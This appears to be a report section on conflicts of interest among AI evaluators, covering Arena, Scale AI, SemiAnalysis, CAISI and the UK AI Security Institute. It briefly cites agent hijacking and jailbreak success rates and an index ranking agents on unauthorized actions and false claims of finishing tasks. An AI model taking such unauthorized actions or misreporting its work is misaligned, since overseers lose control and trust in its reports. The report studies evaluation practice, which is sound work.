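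The data suggests that a ranking site can give large AI companies advantages without charging them. It ends in April 2025, five months before Arena sold its first evaluation, so it cannot show that customers bought better treatment. Singh and colleagues thought some of the problems might have built up gradually through concessions to large companies. Arena had a reason to make such concessions, since Asplund says access to unreleased models is what draws its visitors. Like METR, Arena depended on AI companies for access, and a ban on fees would not have changed that.

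### What Arena changed afterward

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its rulebook as of October 2026, adopts one of them clearly:

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Arena shares the results of private tests only with the company |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed number; the limit is what Arena's systems can handle |
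| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such quota |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has also changed how often it shows each model. Under the rules LMArena (2025) published that September, models with higher ratings appeared more often, which gave the leading companies more data. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), published in April, set equal chances of appearing as the default but still allowed extra appearances for new and leading models. The October rules no longer mention these extra appearances, but they allow adjustments.

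LMArena had promised in its reply that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The rule it adopted is stricter in that it covers every model a company tested anonymously before release, but it requires only "enough" new votes. The mark shows readers that a score may still change, but not whether the company tried two versions or 27. Arena could easily print the number of versions tested beside the score, which would let readers judge how much luck may have contributed.

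Arena tightened its rules in response to the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a public score shortly before a model's release must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the ranking until Arena can retest it. Arena still gives companies conversation data from tests of their unreleased models.

Arena makes other scoring choices that affect its customers. On 30 September 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a new way to calculate how well AI agents respond to correction. The old method gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time, and Arena said this had hidden an advantage of the newest frontier models. The change seems sensible, and Arena explained it publicly and promised to release recalculated scores. But it also helped the kind of company that buys Arena's evaluations, and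 readers can't know whether Arena would have fixed a flaw that favored its customers as quickly.

The following week, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks agents on failures such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. A poor result there could hurt an AI company more than losing a few points in a popularity ranking, especially if governments start consulting the index. Arena's conflict of interest would then become more serious even if its contracts stayed the same.

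### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, also earns money from AI companies. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, told the podcast Latent Space in early 2026 that it sells subscriptions to businesses and private tests to AI companies, but that nobody can pay to appear in its public rankings. They also said they register for some services under other names so that a company can't give them a better model than ordinary customers get. This guards against the Llama 4 problem more directly than a written promise does.

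Artificial Analysis's early investors include Nat Friedman, who also paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Daniel Gross. Both men went to work for Meta in 2025, and Artificial Analysis has ranked Meta's models.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta invested $14.8 billion for 49% of Scale AI, according to Zhang. Scale AI's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI but kept his seat on the board of Scale AI, which scores Meta's models.

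Reuters reported within days that Google, then Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave. Meta's competitors mainly feared that the training data they ordered would reveal their research to Meta, not that Scale AI would mark down their models. Asplund's outside estimate of $1.5 billion in annual revenue suggests that Scale AI kept or replaced much of its business.

Nobody appears to have shown that Scale AI has favored Meta's models since Meta invested in the company. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released Humanity's Last Exam five months before the investment, so Meta's money could not have shaped the original questions. Most of those questions are public, so anyone who doubts a score can run them again.

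Scale AI's own rankings are harder to check because its SEAL evaluations rely on experts and largely private tests. Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, so they have to rely on Scale AI's internal rules. Scale AI also runs SEAL Showdown. The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) describes it as a competitor to Arena that aims for more representative rankings across languages and professions. A shareholder with a 49% stake also creates a deeper conflict than a customer does, because Scale AI can decline a customer's next order but cannot dismiss a shareholder.

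### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main site where developers publish open-weight models and datasets. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Nvidia already owned a small part of it, and Zhang lists Google, Amazon and Salesforce as other investors. A 2023 funding round valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion. The purchase gives the company a single owner in place of several corporate investors with competing interests.

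Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use and also makes AI models. Arena added several of Nvidia's Nemotron models to its rankings in 2026. Trackers can use Hugging Face to see when a developer released a model, how large it is and how often people download it. Singh and colleagues took 14,300 of their records from the history of Arena's ranking, which was stored on Hugging Face. Arena also publishes data there so that outsiders can check its scores.

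There is no sign so far that Nvidia has altered or restricted any of this, though it has had little time to do so. It could make trackers' work harder without falsifying anything, for example by limiting bulk downloads or deleting old records. Published files are fairly safe because other people hold copies and could spot a change. Download counts are more vulnerable because only the host can count downloads. A tracker that relies on Hugging Face can protect itself by saving dated copies of the pages and download counts it uses.

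## SemiAnalysis: chip estimates from a firm that sells to chip companies

SemiAnalysis researches the AI chip industry and sells data on chips, factories and data centers. Its customers include Nvidia, whose chips it rates, and investors who trade on its figures. Its founder, Dylan Patel, owns shares in about 20 start-ups. The firm's public rules on staff trading cover listed companies but do not mention start-ups.

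### Why chip counts matter and who has them

A body verifying a limit on computing power would need chip counts, because the number of chips determines how quickly a party could break the limit. Suppose an agreement caps a training run at 10²⁶ operations, and each chip achieves 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A party with 100,000 chips would reach the cap in 29 days. If it hid a tenth of them from inspectors, the hidden 10,000 would take about 290 days. A national count that is 10% too low could therefore miss enough chips to break the limit in less than a year.

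The companies that make and buy the chips know most of the numbers but keep many of them private. SemiAnalysis says that little information is public and that its own research fills the gap. *AI時代最強情報商 SemiAnalysis如何左右全球半導體市場？*, an article on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, reports that the firm tracks construction at thousands of data centers by satellite, flies drones over building sites and takes chips apart. Patel also goes to more than 40 conferences a year, where he has learned which companies supply which others. He says this information is not public.

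This work is expensive. SemiAnalysis had about 90 employees in 2026, and its reported revenue in 2025 was four times what Epoch AI spent that year. Investors will pay for early figures because they can earn more from them than they cost. Donors to a free public database don't get that return, so commercial firms can afford to collect more detail.

The results are still estimates. For example, two analysts might agree that a Chinese factory made a million AI chips last year, including defective ones. If one assumes that 30% of them worked and the other assumes 50%, they will publish figures of 300,000 and 500,000. A chip maker that wants to sell to China could cite the higher figure as evidence that export controls have failed, and an official defending the controls could cite the lower one. A verification body would want to know who paid each analyst, but it would learn more from each analyst's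 reasons for assuming 30% or 50%.

### What SemiAnalysis sells

Patel started the firm as a blog in 2020, and SemiAnalysis says its newsletter now has more than 318,000 subscribers. Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), which draws on a profile in The Information, reported that most subscribers pay nothing and a minority pay $500 a year. The firm earns much more by selling detailed research and data to start-ups, investment firms and large technology companies. In an older description of its business, SemiAnalysis also offered long-term advisory contracts, custom projects and hourly consulting.

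According to press reports, the firm expected revenue of more than $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million the year before. When an interviewer from the investment firm Sequoia raised a rumor that revenue had passed $100 million, Patel did not confirm it.

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis bought Citrini Research, an investment research firm with about 260,000 newsletter subscribers. A Citrini report had triggered a sell-off in software shares earlier that year. 董, in *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*, relayed Bloomberg's report that the founders had confirmed the deal without giving a price. The purchase takes SemiAnalysis further into advising stock investors.

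SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* describes how the firm handles some of its conflicts of interest. SemiAnalysis has hired an outside compliance firm and monitors employees' trading accounts. It restricts trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities, and in any others that feature prominently in a recent or planned article. A second version, SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* (sic), adds that employees need approval before every trade. SemiAnalysis does not belong to FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, but says its research practices meet FINRA's standards.

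These rules are stricter than anything Epoch AI publishes about its own AI and chip shares, and stricter than some newsletter writers' rules. For instance, Kim's *Policy Change* replaced a ban on owning individual US technology stocks with disclosure of the ones he owns.

But the statement does not name SemiAnalysis's clients or discuss free hardware or stakes in private companies. It says that a qualified supervisor reviews research for institutional investors before publication, but it expressly excludes the newsletter from this review. Journalists and trackers are more likely to quote the newsletter because they can read it without an institutional contract.

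### InferenceX and its hardware donors

InferenceX is a free public test of how well AI chips run trained models. A chip can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, so the test runs each chip at many settings and plots its total output against the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis launched it in October 2025 under the name InferenceMAX and reruns it every night as the software changes.

InferenceX would be useful to a verification body that has to compare different chips. If one party owns Nvidia chips and another owns AMD chips, inspectors need a rate for converting between them. InferenceX could give only a rough rate, because it measures how chips perform when running models, and an agreement might limit training models.

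The chip makers supply much of the hardware. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) thanked the contributors by name in *InferenceMAX™*, and the list was longer in the second version.

| Contributor | What it provided | Does SemiAnalysis rate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Access to its newest systems and to four years of older models; engineers to validate and tune the settings | Yes |
| AMD | Its MI355X chips and earlier ones; dozens of engineers | Yes |
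| Crusoe, CoreWeave, Nebius, TensorWave, Oracle and Together AI | Computing power | Not in InferenceX, but SemiAnalysis has a separate ranking of cloud companies |

In Sequoia's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Patel valued the donated hardware at more than $50 million and expected the total to pass $100 million once it included Google's and Amazon's chips. The lower figure is two and a half times the firm's reported revenue for 2025. That figure probably overstates the value of the gift, because Nvidia provided access to machines and may still own them. However, a company that lends hardware can take it back, so SemiAnalysis depends on the chip makers in much the way METR depends on AI companies for unreleased models.

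SemiAnalysis pays for some of the work itself. AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research* says the firm reported spending more than $3 million on the data behind AgentX, a test of AI agents' workloads.

SemiAnalysis asked Nvidia and AMD to submit settings close to the ones they recommend to customers. It had not said whether a chip could warm up before the timing began, and Nvidia's submission for one model included a warm-up. AMD noticed late in the process and asked whether it could do the same. The three companies agreed to ban warm-ups for the time being and to make that test up to five times longer. Chen and colleagues blamed their own unclear rules and told readers what had happened.

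The episode is reassuring about the Nvidia-AMD comparison, because each company has a strong reason to check the other's settings, but companies outside the project have no chance to do the same. The first two releases covered only Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so they would not have helped anyone convert Chinese chips into a common unit.

Nvidia did best overall in the version released in February 2026. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that AMD matched or beat Nvidia in some simpler settings but could not compete when a system combined the three main techniques that leading AI laboratories use. Both companies gave free hardware, so that does not explain Nvidia's lead.

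Help from engineers could matter more. Patel and colleagues reported that software improvements almost doubled the output of AMD's chips on one model in less than two months. A chip maker can therefore raise its score by assigning more engineers to the test, without changing the chip. This may be fair to customers, since they would get the same software, but the score then partly measures the chip maker's engineering effort.

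InferenceX has strong safeguards against favoritism. SemiAnalysis publishes the code, settings and results, so anyone with the same chips can repeat a test. It also runs the tests itself, whereas in MLPerf, an older industry benchmark, chip makers choose what to submit. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* noted that AMD had submitted nothing for two of the models and that Google had left out its latest chips.

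Both main donors use the results in their marketing. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ In the Media* lists a video in which AMD claims efficiency gains of up to tenfold, and another in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, discusses the test in October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ supporters* carries praise from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face. These endorsements show that the industry finds the test useful, but companies rarely praise a test that makes them look bad.

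### Huang's praise and the Rubin note

In March 2026, Huang praised Patel by name at Nvidia's developer conference and spent about five minutes on the InferenceX results, with SemiAnalysis's logo on the screen. Several days later, Patel published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's Rubin chips. He told The Information that the note showed flattery would not stop him from criticizing Nvidia.

The note is evidence that Huang's praise did not keep Patel silent. Patel also had reason to expect consequences because, by his account, Nvidia had once briefly barred him from its events after he published some of its planned announcements.

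But the note can't show that SemiAnalysis treats Nvidia fairly in general. Patel chose the example himself, and a firm could criticize one product while favoring another. A proper test would compare all of the firm's forecasts about Nvidia, and separately those about AMD, with what later happened. The note also has no bearing on how SemiAnalysis set up InferenceX.

It also doesn't show that SemiAnalysis is independent of investors. Many funds pay the firm for early news of trouble with Nvidia's chips, so a note that displeases one customer could please dozens of others.

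A finding from September 2026 is better evidence because it directly compares products. According to a headline that 董 links to, SemiAnalysis found that Google's Ironwood chip was up to 50% ahead of Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar. The B200 was no longer Nvidia's newest chip, and Google also supports InferenceX, but a firm that mainly wanted to please Nvidia would be very unlikely to publish that result.

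### Pressure from the companies it rates

Patel says every major company in the world pays for SemiAnalysis's data and reports. Even if he exaggerates, the firm often writes about its own clients. A credit rating agency has a similar conflict of interest when it charges the companies whose debt it rates. Chip makers also give the firm information. In *Careers*, SemiAnalysis asks future analysts to build relationships with suppliers and large cloud companies and use those conversations in research. An analyst who writes harshly about a supplier could lose the firm both a client and a source.

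Jon Stevens, chief executive of the AI start-up Hot Aisle, made a much more serious accusation in late 2025. He said SemiAnalysis publishes exaggerated attacks on companies, which then buy its consulting under pressure and get gentler coverage. 聯合新聞網's *殺翻光通訊後 SemiAnalysis惹議 業界揭其劣跡 許多公司慘遭魔手* reports that his main example was AMD. SemiAnalysis attacked AMD's chips in December 2024, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, met Patel soon afterward. Stevens thought the coverage then softened.

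Stevens offered no proof that AMD paid for the meeting, but he quoted an observer who would have been very surprised if it had not. AMD's software also got better, as the public InferenceX results show, which could explain a change in tone. In February 2026, more than a year after the meeting, SemiAnalysis was still telling readers that AMD could not compete with Nvidia in the settings that matter most to leading laboratories. SemiAnalysis could answer the accusation more easily if it published a list of clients, as Epoch AI does.

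### Pressure from customers who trade on the figures

Investors want figures that are early, surprising and unknown to other traders, though not necessarily flattering to anyone. According to 鉅亨網, institutional clients receive SemiAnalysis's reports first, and small investors often learn why a share has fallen only after the fall. That may be normal in financial research, but it gives the firm a reason to keep its best data private. It also gives the firm a reason to focus on questions that move share prices, such as next quarter's chip sales, rather than those a verification body would care more about, such as where last year's chips are now.

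A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows the risk of this conflict of interest. In early June, SemiAnalysis reported that co-packaged optics, which builds optical connections into a chip's package, would not reach mass production until 2028 or 2029. Optics shares fell sharply. Another pessimistic report that month, on memory chips, preceded a 13% fall in the shares of the memory maker Micron. On 30 June, the fund company Tema launched a memory fund and an optics fund with SemiAnalysis. The optics fund held some of the shares that had just fallen.

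TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026) described critics' complaint that SemiAnalysis was acting as both player and referee. The critics suspected it had pushed prices down so that the funds could buy cheaply. Defenders replied that the optics fund was small and that such funds take months to prepare, so the timing was a coincidence.

The defense is plausible, and a gloomy report would also be an odd way to attract buyers to an optics fund. But if the funds took months to prepare, SemiAnalysis was probably already working on them when it published the June reports. In that case it had a conflict of interest, whatever its motives, and readers needed to know. The compliance statement says that the firm gives no investment advice, which is hard to reconcile with a partnership in funds that hold particular shares.

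### Patel's own investments

Patel's roughly 20 start-ups include Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and Enfabrica, a chip company that made a deal worth more than $900 million with Nvidia in September 2025. Patel's gain from the deal, if any, is not public. A large gain would have given him a tie to Nvidia separate from SemiAnalysis's sales.

Patel has also invested in companies that SemiAnalysis rates. He set up an investment vehicle to raise money for Fluidstack, which received a Gold rating in ClusterMax, SemiAnalysis's ranking of cloud companies. Patel points out that Prime Intellect, another company he has invested in, received only Bronze. Vincent Weisser, a co-founder of Prime Intellect, told reporters he believed Patel could act independently of his financial interests.

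The Bronze rating shows that Patel's money does not guarantee a top rating, but not that Fluidstack earned its Gold. Comparing the two ratings would need to account for the size of each stake. Weisser's opinion is somewhat credible because his own company was rated poorly, but he is speaking about one of his investors. Prime Intellect also appears on the InferenceX supporters page.

Fluidstack is also involved in a lawsuit brought by Wei Zhou, a former SemiAnalysis employee. Zhou alleges that Patel asked him to put inside information about Fluidstack into SemiAnalysis's research, and fired him when he refused. Patel says in a counterclaim that he fired Zhou for rudeness to colleagues, coming to work drunk and other misconduct. Both declined to discuss the case. Wallstreetcn reported that several clients called SemiAnalysis to ask how it handled their information, and that the firm planned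 to commission an outside report to reassure them.

The firm's trading rules do little about this kind of conflict. A list of restricted securities can stop an analyst from buying Nvidia shares before a report, but Patel can keep a stake in a private start-up for years while his firm rates it. The usual remedy is recusal, which here would mean keeping Patel out of any work on companies he has invested in. Apollo Research does this with its staff. Recusal is harder for a founder, because his employees would know they were rating his investment.

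### How well paying customers enforce accuracy

SemiAnalysis has a strong commercial reason to get its numbers right. A fund that loses money on a wrong estimate can cancel its contract, and a cloud company that buys the wrong chips because of an inaccurate rating wastes far more than it paid for the data. Customers also have opposing interests, since chip makers want high ratings and chip buyers want accurate ones. A donor-funded tracker faces less of this pressure because its readers lose nothing by continuing to use a free database.

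The risk of losing customers works best as a check on analysts when clients can soon find out whether an estimate was right. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, so clients can quickly see whether an estimate was close. No one publishes regular counts of chips that a government has hidden, so an analyst could be wrong about those for years without losing a customer. A verification body would care most about these hidden chips.

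Some customers can also profit from an error, so paying customers punish some mistakes much more than others. A client that receives a report early can sell before other investors react and make money even if the report later proves wrong. A chip maker loses nothing when its chips are rated too favorably.

InferenceX is SemiAnalysis's most checkable product, since it is free and anyone can inspect its code. The firm sells its detailed models of the chip supply chain and would lose income if it published them, so outsiders can't examine them in the same way. A verification body would need those models for chip counts.

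### When others reuse a paid estimate

A paid estimate can reach readers who have never heard of the firm that made it. In 2026, for example, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dylan Patel, his roommate but not a relative, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Dwarkesh Patel began with a SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would together spend $600 billion on capital projects that year. He put the price of renting computing power at $10 billion to $13 billion a year for each gigawatt and concluded that $600 billion corresponded to nearly 50 gigawatts.

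Someone could repeat the 50-gigawatt number without mentioning SemiAnalysis, but it would still depend on SemiAnalysis's forecast. If the forecast were 20% too high, the number would also be 20% too high. The risk is small here because the four companies publish their capital spending, so anyone can check the starting figure later. Readers couldn't do the same for an estimate of a factory's output if its owner kept the output secret.

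A public tracker that reuses an analyst's estimate inherits the analyst's conflict of interest, even if the tracker takes no money from chip makers and owns no shares in them. The estimate still reflects choices made by a firm that does business with those companies. The tracker can reduce the problem by checking the estimate against data the analyst did not supply, such as a data center's electricity use. If it only copies the number, readers may think the figure is more independent than it is because the tracker itself has no financial ties to chip makers.

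Reuse can also create false agreement. In the invented Chinese example, one tracker might take the figure of 500,000 chips from the analyst and another from a newspaper that quoted the analyst. A verification body would then see two sources in agreement, although only one person had made an estimate. If the analyst's contract also barred the trackers from sharing the underlying data, the verification body could not show an accused government how the analyst had reached the number.

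## Government institutes: CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute as measurers and funders

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are publicly funded, so a company whose model does badly in their tests cannot cut their income. Public funding creates a different conflict of interest, because a government usually wants its own country's AI companies to lead and may also want investment from them or evidence for its export controls. The clearest example is CAISI's series of reports on Chinese models, which began with DeepSeek in September 2025.

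### The DeepSeek report of 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* listed its new priorities, including supporting American innovation and looking for backdoors in rival countries' models. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

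The first report compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarized the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

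| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cybersecurity | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking (planting instructions that divert an AI agent from its task) | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey than those using leading US models |
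| Jailbreaking (wording a request to get past a model's refusals) | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, US models 8% |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

Lutnick presented the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." But CAISI warned that its measurements had known limitations and that including a model was not a claim that it was better than any other, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

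Eric Hartford, who develops open models with the usual refusals removed, called the report a political hit piece. He complained in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that nobody could reproduce results from private benchmarks, that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama, and that it had looked for Chinese bias but not American bias. He also objected that national security warnings blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy of the model, which doesn't.

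Some of this is right. The private benchmarks are an obstacle, and a test for one country's propaganda is of little use for comparing it with another's. But CAISI did include an open American model, gpt-oss. Hartford also described the cost finding as a price per token, but it was the cost of reaching similar performance. The report's worst problem was probably Lutnick's statement, because it gave Chinese readers a reason to dismiss even the results that anyone could check.

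### How CAISI arrived at an eight-month gap

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the best US models. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of models only two months old. DeepSeek had chosen the benchmarks itself, so it had a conflict of interest too.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

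p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ converts any number into a probability and gives one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. The eight months come from V4 Pro's similarity to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

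Most of the gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in points | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% | 39 | Yes |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 34 | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 | No |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 7 | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 | Yes |
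| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 5 | Yes |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 | Yes |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 | Yes |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 | Yes |

Outsiders cannot get the tasks for two of these three, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from a subset of tasks. A skeptic could say that the American lead appears mainly where outsiders can't check the results. CAISI could reply that private tasks are the better test, because a developer can't have trained on them, and that the mathematics benchmarks are too easy to separate the best models. Both points are fair. An outsider could help settle the dispute by running V4 Pro on all of CTF-Archive-Diamond, since the tasks are public and anyone can download the model.

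CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That would prevent it from dropping tests that DeepSeek passed, but not from choosing tests of skills in which US models were already known to be strong. CAISI also weighted its five subject areas equally, so the single private benchmark for abstract reasoning counted as much as all three mathematics tests together.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that the gap between the US and China was widening in CAISI's chart but roughly constant in the Artificial Analysis index. The Decoder suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. But CAISI and Artificial Analysis use different tests, so their results could differ without any bias, and Artificial Analysis has a possible conflict of interest of its own because it earns money from AI companies.

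CAISI has also published results that its government would not have chosen. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable US model, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and reported that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. CAISI also used the developer's own prompt for the mathematics tests, which it would hardly have done if it mainly wanted to make Chinese models look bad, since GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower without that prompt.

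### Kimi K3 and the choice of subject

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. A week later, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint test of its cybersecurity skills, the latest of CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind:

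| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model gained full control of the target program | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Score on ExploitBench, the source of those 41 tasks | 32% | 24% | Well above Kimi K3 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which the institutes took to mean it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself. They called the results preliminary and said Moonshot's hosting of the model had limited which tests they could run. Lutnick publicly cited the report as evidence that the United States still led.

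Arena and the two institutes could all be right, since building a web page and breaking into a network are different skills. Cybersecurity is a proper subject for a security institute, but US models also had a large lead in it. A government can therefore get a welcome headline by asking its institute a question whose answer it already suspects.

The institutes tested the US models with some safeguards switched off so that the models would not refuse the tasks. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI used these versions of the US models to compare capabilities, but used the public versions to compare safety. Each choice is sensible by itself, and CAISI disclosed both. Together, they let the US models appear at their most capable in one comparison and at their safest in the other, although customers can't buy a version that is both. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's safety tests on a downloaded copy without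 outer safeguards, to match how the model would run on a customer's own servers.

### What others could repeat

CAISI's findings differ greatly in how well an outsider could check them.

| Finding | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|
| A downloadable Chinese model's score on a public benchmark | Yes, with enough computing power; CAISI publishes its main settings |
| Scores on PortBench or on CAISI's private hijacking test | No, unless CAISI shares the tasks |
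| Scores of US models with safeguards switched off | Only if the companies agree |
| "About 8 months" behind | In part; the method is public, but some of the data isn't, and the weighting is a choice |
| Number of misleading Communist Party narratives | Only by someone who accepts CAISI's view of what is misleading |
| "American AI dominates" | No; this is an official's opinion |

Even the results that are easiest to check vary. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. Three points hardly matter when comparing it with models that score twice as high, but they could decide whether a model had crossed a fixed limit in a treaty.

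The UK institute also provides a partial check on CAISI's cybersecurity result. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quoted the UK institute's estimate that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes closed models.) The UK institute found GLM-5.2 closest to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, and CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. This agreement is good evidence that CAISI did not bias its result. It is weaker evidence than two fully separate measurements would be, because the institutes cooperate and CAISI runs its tests with the UK institute's software, Inspect.

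### Control over what CAISI publishes

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

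The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports still came out in July. Whatever the reason for the exception, both were about Chinese models. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with US developers, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Few of those results are public. Even if every report on a Chinese model is accurate, readers will learn far more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

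CAISI's supporters value it partly for its public comparisons with Chinese models. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it keep publishing where possible. He praised the comparisons and said its research helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd, 2026). In November, a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called on the country to "Build the American Alternative" to Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese diplomat could quote either document to argue that CAISI serves an industrial policy.

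By November, CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing. The government had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials as saying that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might change or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more money. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration also declined that month to release key documents on its voluntary testing program, despite an earlier agreement to settle a lawsuit over them.

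Officials may have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But the center's ability to publish is less protected than Epoch AI's was with FrontierMath. That contract at least guaranteed Epoch AI's right to publish a bad score for OpenAI.

Public funding has not ended the center's ties to companies either. The center needs their consent to test unreleased models, and OpenAI has lobbied for it to receive more money and responsibility. In October, the center released its first benchmark with Scale AI, a set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale AI had already scored about 30 leading models on it. Meta, which owns part of Scale AI, also makes models that the government may want to test.

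### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute is much larger than CAISI. AP put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year and the UK institute's budget at about eight times that, or $80 million. Transformer estimated that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. With that much public money, the institute does not need fees from AI companies.

The UK AI Security Institute needs AI companies' cooperation because it has no legal power to demand access to their models. The British government also wants things from the same companies. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that covered the use of AI in public services as well as security research. A harsh report could therefore embarrass ministers seeking a company's investment, even if it did the institute no harm.

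Companies also contribute to the institute's Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with about £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its initial backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI added £5.6 million in 2026. OpenAI's contribution is roughly a tenth of the institute's annual budget and pays for grants instead of testing, so the institute could manage without it. The conflict is modest, but the institute has enough public money to avoid it by not accepting contributions from companies it tests.

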